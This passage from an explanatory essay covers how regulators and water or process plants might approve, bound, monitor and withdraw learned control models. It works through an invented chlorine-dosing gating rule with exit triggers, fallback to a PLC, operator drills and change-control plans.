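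Requiring a regulator to approve every version of a model would be a mistake. If a company retrains its model monthly and each review takes three months, the regulator has three versions under review at any time, and each is three months out of date when approved. If 200 waterworks did this, 600 reviews would be open at once. The regulator would have to hire many more people or skim the files. Skimming would be worse than having no review, because the company could then point to official approval of a model that nobody had properly examined.

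The nuclear rules suggest a better arrangement, in which the regulator approves the boundaries. For the hill tank, the regulator could examine the 3.5 to 4.5 metre range, the limiter and the separate switch just once. The company could then retrain the model as often as it liked, if the plant could tolerate anything the new version did within those boundaries. The company would have to return to the regulator if it wanted to lower the minimum level or remove the switch.

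Notification takes much less work. The company tells the regulator which model it will use, what the model can change and what protects the plant if the model fails. Even a small regulator would then learn that, say, 40 utilities rely on the same vendor's model, which no single utility is likely to notice, and could warn all 40 after the first failure. A 30-day wait before the model takes control would also give the regulator time to object. But as with an operator's veto, the lack of an objection might only mean that nobody had reviewed the notice.

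Critics may underestimate the case for letting a company authorise its own models. The company knows its valves, staff and neighbours better than a government official does, and if a model only suggests when to inspect a pump, the effort of a public review is better spent elsewhere. Self-authorisation works badly when the company gains from a risk that other people carry, or when it has nobody who can judge the model. Both problems are common enough in small utilities that self-authorisation shouldn't be the rule for everything outside nuclear power.

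Whether a regulator requires prior approval, notification or neither should probably depend on the worst command the model could send and on what would stop it. Prior approval is worth the delay if a learned model performs a safety function whose failure could kill people, or if no independent protection would prevent the model from causing that kind of harm. For other closed-loop control in critical infrastructure, the company needs to notify the regulator. The company can usually decide on advisory uses itself, unless they replace an existing safeguard or leave the operator too little time to refuse. Under this scheme, the water company would notify the regulator about its set-point model, but it would need permission to replace the switch at 4.8 metres with a learned trip if an overflow could kill someone.

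Companies would then have an incentive to claim protection they don't have, because the claim would let them give notice instead of seeking approval. The notice should therefore include the date and result of the last physical test of each protective device. For the hill tank, a technician would have to lift the float, confirm that the pump stopped, and sign the result.

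## Writing the rule into operating procedures

The company has to turn its decision into a procedure that people on shift can follow, because an operator who sees two gauges disagree can't work out what to do from a regulator's approval or a notice in a file. Most process plants can add the procedure to documents they already keep.

### The documents a plant already has

American chemical plants work under *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. The rule requires written procedures for every phase of operation, including temporary operation and emergency shutdown. For each operating limit, the procedures must explain what happens if the plant goes beyond it and how to correct or avoid that. The employer must make qualified operators responsible for emergency shutdown and certify every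 year that the procedures are current and accurate.

The rule covers processes with at least 1,500 pounds (680 kg) of chlorine, so a waterworks that uses 39 kg a day could come under it by keeping two and a half weeks' supply. It exempts remote sites that staff visit only periodically. J. J. Keller's *Operating procedures* reproduces a similar duty from the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program, which requires the owner to make any necessary updates to the procedures before a process starts up after a major change. Both rules aim to stop chlorine from escaping, so a company that applies them to a dosing model must itself add the hazard of too little chlorine in the water.

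Grid control rooms have their own operating plans and limits. NERC's standards also give system operators authority over planned outages of monitoring and control equipment. A grid company could treat a model update as a planned outage, so that nobody replaces the software while the operator is dealing with a storm.

Management of change is the formal review and approval that a plant requires before it alters equipment, software or procedures. OSHA's rule lists five matters that the company must address before any change:

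| Matter | Question for a learned model |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | What does the model do better than the present controller, and which tests support that? |
| Effect on safety and health | What is the worst command the plant would accept from it? |
| Changes to operating procedures | What will operators stop doing, and what must they start doing? |
| Time period | When does the permission end? |
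| Authorisation | Who approves the design, accepts the risk and enables the model? |

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. The exemption suits a pump, whose specification covers flow, pressure and materials. But two models can meet a specification that lists only inputs and outputs and still choose very different doses. The company should therefore treat every retraining as a change, even though a vendor could argue that a retrained model with the same inputs and outputs is a replacement in kind.

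A pre-startup safety review is the last check before a plant runs. Reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place and every operator has finished training. OSHA requires a review of a modified plant only if the modification changes the plant's recorded safety information, such as its safe limits for temperature or flow. A model that works within the existing limits arguably changes none of that information, so a company might legally skip the review, but doing so would be unwise.

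In August 2008 Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in Institute, West Virginia, after replacing a pressure vessel and upgrading the control system. A reaction ran out of control and the vessel exploded, killing two employees whom the control room had sent to find out why the pressure was rising. The US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), lists an inadequate pre-startup review and inadequate training on the new control system among the contributing factors. According to the report, managers had assumed that operators' experience with a similar upgrade on other equipment would carry over. The new system was conventional, but a company installing its second learned model could easily make the same assumption.

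### Bypasses as a precedent

Plants sometimes have to switch off a protective device, for example to test a gauge without stopping production. Engineers call this a bypass or a defeat. The controls on bypasses are a good precedent for controls on a learned model's authority, because a bypass and a grant of authority both need a named approver, a time limit and a record that the next shift will read.

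Marsh's *Managing the Defeat of Safety Instrumented System Trips and Alarms*, an insurance broker's standard for oil, gas and petrochemical plants, lets the senior person on shift approve routine bypasses that end within the shift or the working day. A senior site manager must approve any other bypass. Marsh wants a maximum duration, ideally between one and four weeks, after which the bypass becomes a temporary change with its own review and end date. A register in the control room records the reason, the precautions, the deadline for restoring the device and who signed. The incoming shift reviews the register, and staff compare it with the lights and key positions on the panel.

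The process-safety standard IEC 61511 has similar requirements. Instrumentation Tools reports that operators must know what to do before and during a bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last. Marszal says in the *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast* that a device can't stay in bypass forever.

In March 1987, a vessel exploded at the Grangemouth refinery in Scotland and killed one person. Someone had disconnected a low-level trip several years earlier, so a valve that the trip should have closed stayed open and high-pressure hydrogen broke through into the vessel. CSB found that operators at Bayer had also overridden safety systems during earlier startups to work around an undersized heater.

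A company can apply this experience to learned models by forbidding a model to control equipment while the trip behind it is in bypass. It can also enter each model in the bypass register, so that the incoming shift finds every disabled protection and every active model in one place. Marsh suggests considering a limit on the number of simultaneous bypasses. A similar limit on models makes sense if one operator may have to take over from all of them.

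### A rule for chlorine dosing

Suppose the water company also runs the treatment works that fills the hill tank. The works treats 900 m³ of river water an hour. It adds chlorine as the water enters a 600 m³ contact tank, which takes 40 minutes to pass through. Organic matter in the water uses up some of the chlorine (the demand), and what remains (the residual) protects the water on its way to the town:

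residual = dose − demand

With a dose of 1.8 mg/L and a demand of 0.8, the residual is 1.0 mg/L. The company wants it between 0.5 and 2.0. The PLC multiplies the dose by the flow to get the feed rate, here 1.8 × 900 = 1,620 grams an hour.

Under conventional control, the chlorine dose is 2.0 mg/L except in storms. A learned model instead uses river and treated-water readings to choose a dose every 15 minutes. If the dose averages 1.8 mg/L, the plant uses about 4.3 kg less chlorine a day. A separate trip, with its own analyser and sample pipe, stops the pumps to the town if the chlorine residual falls below 0.4 mg/L or rises above 3.0 mg/L. The hill tank can then supply the town for several hours.

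The company's gating rule might look like this. The numbers are invented, and a real works would have to base its own on its water, equipment and legal limits.

| Part | Text of the rule |
|---|---|
| Model | Chlorine dose model, version 3.2. The gateway compares the file's fingerprint with the approved one every hour. |
| What it may write | The chlorine dose set point only, from 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L, changing by at most 0.1 mg/L every 15 minutes. |
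| Operating envelope | Flow of 600 to 1,000 m³/h, demand of 0.6 to 1.0 mg/L, river turbidity (cloudiness) up to 20 units, water temperature of 4 to 20°C. |
| Entry conditions checked by the PLC | All readings inside the envelope for six hours, with turbidity below 15. Both residual analysers within 0.1 mg/L of each other for an hour. |
| Entry conditions checked by the operator | A hand sample from this shift is within 0.2 mg/L of both analysers. Nobody is working on the dosing equipment. The residual trip is in service. |
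| Who may enable and stop it | An operator on shift who has completed a takeover drill in the past 90 days may enable it with a key switch. Anyone on shift, or the vendor, may stop it. |
| What the operator sees | Who or what is setting the dose, the dose requested and the dose accepted, both residuals, the predicted residual, the reading closest to its exit limit, and the days left before expiry. |
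| Exit triggers | The analysers differ by more than 0.15 mg/L for five minutes. The residual is outside 0.7 to 1.7 mg/L for ten minutes. Any envelope reading is missing or out of range for ten minutes. The model misses two updates in a row. The fingerprint is wrong. The trip acts or goes into bypass. Security staff report an alert about the model, its server or its account. |
| Fallback | The PLC moves the dose to 2.0 mg/L in steps of 0.1 every five minutes. The operator may enter a different dose from the storm table at any time. Staff test the handover every week. |
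| After an exit | The operator records the cause and repeats the entry checks. After three automatic exits in 24 hours, the model stays off until the process engineer has found the cause. |
| Log | Every input, request, accepted dose, version, change of mode and reason, with the time, under the model's own identity. Staff keep it for two years. |
| Expiry | At 10 am on the 90th day, or the last working day before it. The PLC then starts the fallback and refuses to enable the model. |

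If the envelope readings are right, the dose limits and the envelope together keep the residual between 0.5 and 1.9 mg/L. At the highest permitted demand, the lowest dose leaves 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 mg/L, and at the lowest demand, the highest dose leaves 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9 mg/L. The company can therefore tolerate any dose the model can choose. The conditions for entry are stricter than those for exit, for the same reason that a limiter needs a latch.

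The PLC applies the limits and triggers, because a fault in the model's server could disable them if they ran there. Engineers have used this arrangement before. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* reports that they wrapped the complex controllers in some very high-impact digital systems with a simple logic device that they could test fully.

An operator handling an alarm can't read the whole table. For planned bypasses, Marsh recommends a "prompt and verification" sheet that operators follow step by step and use to log what they did. The works could keep a similar card for exits: check that the dose is moving to 2.0, take a hand sample, look at the storm table if the river is cloudy, and record the cause.

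### Four shifts at the works

On an ordinary morning the operator's hand sample reads 1.02 mg/L and the analysers read 0.98 and 1.05. Nobody is working on the dosing equipment and the trip is in service, so the operator turns the key. In the afternoon the river warms, demand rises from 0.8 to 0.9 mg/L, and the model raises the dose from 1.8 to 1.9 mg/L. The operator approves none of the dose changes individually and spends perhaps ten minutes of the shift on the model.

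On another day, dirt builds up on the model's analyser and makes its reading fall by 0.2 mg/L an hour, so the model adds chlorine. After 45 minutes the two analysers differ by 0.15 mg/L, and about five minutes later the PLC starts the fallback. The model can make at most four changes in that time, so the dose reaches no more than 2.2 mg/L and the true residual no more than 1.4 mg/L. If the reading had drifted upwards instead, the model would have cut the dose, but only to its lower limit of 1.5 mg/L, which leaves a true residual of 0.7 mg/L.

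The agreement test doesn't help if both analysers draw water from the same blocked pipe, because their stale readings will match. The operator's hand sample catches this, but only once a shift. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including other sensors and their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

The hardest test is a storm, when heavy rain washes soil into the river and the model's training data include nothing like it. The PLC takes over ten minutes after turbidity passes 20 units. Chlorine demand has not changed yet, because the cloudy water needs three hours to pass through the earlier stages of treatment. The operator therefore has time to look up the chlorine dose in the storm table, which is 2.6 mg/L, and enter it before the water arrives. Demand then rises to 1.7 mg/L, leaving a residual of 0.9 mg/L.

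A rule that relied on the residual alone would have reacted far too late. At a dose of 1.8, the residual would have dropped to 0.1, and by the time the analysers showed the drop, the contact tank would have held 40 minutes' worth of poorly protected water. Even if the model had started correcting the dose immediately, it would have needed four updates to add the 0.4 mg/L needed to restore a residual of 0.5, and the corrected water would have taken another 40 minutes to pass through the tank.

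In the last case, at 2:10 am, a network monitor detects a login to the model's server from the vendor's account, with no work order open. The operator stops the model and takes a hand sample, since an intruder might also have changed the readings on the screen. Security staff disconnect the server. Before the model can return, they must restore it from a clean backup, check its fingerprint, replace its passwords and sign the register. If this takes three weeks, the works uses about 90 kg more chlorine without the model, so staff have little reason to rush these steps.

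CISA advises companies to put such steps in their incident plans, including how to bypass or replace an AI system. It also prefers designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. That suits an advisory model, but a closed-loop model needs some way to send data back in. The chlorine rule limits that data to a single number, which the PLC checks.

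### Handing over without a jolt

Bumpless transfer is a handover in which the command to the equipment doesn't jump. Suppose a model has been running the hill tank's pump directly at 62% speed and the fixed control law takes over. To start from the model's last command, the controller resets the law's second term, I, which normally builds up from past errors:

I = last command − Kp × e

With Kp at 20 percentage points per metre and the level 0.1 metres low, the integral term I must start at 62 − 2 = 60. If the controller used a value of 45 left over from the last time it ran, the pump would drop immediately to 47%. Such a sudden drop can send a pressure surge down a long main.

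A fallback that makes the handover smooth by holding the model's last output also keeps any error in that output. If a false reading has led the model to cut the chlorine dose to 1.5, the dose stays at 1.5. The chlorine rule therefore starts from the last accepted dose and moves towards 2.0, reaching it within 25 minutes. When the operator enables the model again, its rate limit should likewise start from the dose then in use.

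Operators also need practice at taking over from the model. OSHA's rule requires refresher training at least every three years, which is too seldom for someone who may have to dose chlorine by hand on any shift. The works could remove the model from control once a week, at a time the operator doesn't know in advance. The operator would then calculate the feed rate (2.0 × 900 = 1,800 grams an hour), set it by hand within 15 minutes, and check the chlorine residual when that water leaves the contact tank. The exercise can begin with a test of the automatic handover.

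With 12 operators, each has a drill every 84 days. If one week's drill is missed, the gap grows to 91 days and someone can no longer enable the model, so the company needs a few spare sessions. Quiet weekday drills are also poor preparation for a storm, so operators should practise storm conditions on a simulator with other alarms sounding.

### How authority ends or continues

The chlorine model predicts the residual 40 minutes ahead, so its accuracy is easy to check against later readings. If the average error was 0.05 mg/L in the approval tests, the company might investigate when the weekly average reaches 0.08 mg/L and withdraw the model's authority at 0.12 mg/L. A technician should check the analysers first, because a dirty analyser can increase the measured error just as a drifting model can.

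The weekly average error covers 672 predictions, so four predictions in one hour that are each wrong by 0.5 mg/L would raise it by less than 0.003 mg/L. The average helps detect slow drift but will rarely reveal a sudden failure, which the exit triggers have to catch. A model can also predict well even when its predictions don't depend on its own commands, as happened with the networks in the two commercial buildings. Each month, staff can check for this by raising the dose by 0.1 mg/L and seeing whether the predicted residual rises by about the same amount.

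A vendor update needs fresh approval for the same reason retraining does, even if the vendor calls it a minor fix. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the company may be unable to inspect the file, and the vendor could change the model without changing its name. The contract then has to commit the vendor to a specific version and require notice of any replacement. If the vendor won't agree, the company can't fill in the first line of the rule and should keep the model in advisory mode.

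A model that learns while it runs makes that line meaningless within hours. It is safest to let a copy learn in shadow mode while a frozen version controls the dose, then approve the copy as a new version. Continuous learning in the controlling version is defensible only where the plant can tolerate anything the model might do within its limits. Even then, the drift figures no longer describe one model, so they are of little use in predicting how the next version will behave.

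Repeating the full approval for every retraining would be slow, and a company might leave an outdated model in service to avoid it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem for medical devices in its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Examples in the December 2024 edition include software for ventilator settings, which is closer to process control than reading an X-ray is. According to *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), by the law firm Ballard Spahr, a change outside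 the plan needs a new submission, and the plan must state whether updates are automatic or manual and whether they apply everywhere or only at some sites.

For the chlorine model, the plan might allow retraining on new records from the same works, with the same inputs and dose limits. The new version would have to pass the original tests, including one on a full year of records kept out of its training, and run in shadow mode for two weeks. In a replay of the past year, its dose would always have to stay within 0.2 mg/L of the present version's. The operations and safety approvers would then sign a one-page summary of the results. A new sensor, a wider range or a different type of model would require the full process.

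Under this plan, five successive updates could each move the dose by 0.2 mg/L and together shift it by 1.0 mg/L, the model's whole range, without breaking the rule. The company should therefore also compare each new version with the one it originally approved. The medical precedent also has limits, because an outside regulator reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas a water company would usually approve its own.

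Withdrawing a model can affect other software. If the program that orders chlorine reads the model's forecasts, it may keep using the last forecast after the model is withdrawn. CISA recommends keeping an inventory of AI components and the components that rely on them, which would show staff what else to check.

### Where written rules fail

Every condition should state which instrument or person checks it, how often, and what happens if the check is impossible. In the chlorine rule, for example, a missing reading counts as a failed one. Nobody on shift can check a condition like "the model may run in normal conditions", because the operator has to guess what is normal. "When conditions resemble the training data" is worse, because the operator has never seen the data.

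Too many manual checks have a similar effect. If enabling the model required 12 two-minute checks, an operator on a busy night might tick the boxes from memory instead of taking 24 minutes to do them. The chlorine rule leaves the operator only the three checks that the PLC can't do. An auditor can compare the hand-sample times in the log with the sampling room's door records, or ask an operator to demonstrate the checks.

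An expiry date can also become a formality. A company with 30 models on 90-day permissions has about 120 renewals a year, more than two a week, and an engineer could easily start signing them in batches. Longer permissions for models that can do little harm would leave more time to review the others. The company might also allow only one 14-day extension, so that a late review doesn't make a permission permanent. Marsh recommends that managers track how many bypasses have been extended, how many are overdue and how often the same one recurs, and these counts would work just as well for models.

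The most dangerous mistake is an exit trigger that hands control to the operator when they are least able to take it. Suppose one operator watches five treatment works on the same river, and the storm triggers the removal of all five models from control within minutes. If each works needs 15 minutes of attention, the operator won't get to the last one for an hour. The chlorine fallback can run unattended for that hour, because the cloudy water won't reach the chlorine for nearly three hours. If nobody acted, the dose of 2.0 would eventually leave a residual of only 0.3, and the trip would stop the pumps.

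Where the fallback is a person with no automatic controller behind them, as is probably the case at the Japanese distillation column, the same wait could be too long. Removing the model from control may then be more dangerous than leaving it in control for a few minutes within tighter limits. Engineers can check this by applying the rule to records of the worst days of the past few years and noting, each time it would have removed the model, how long the fallback could have run unattended and what else the operator was doing.
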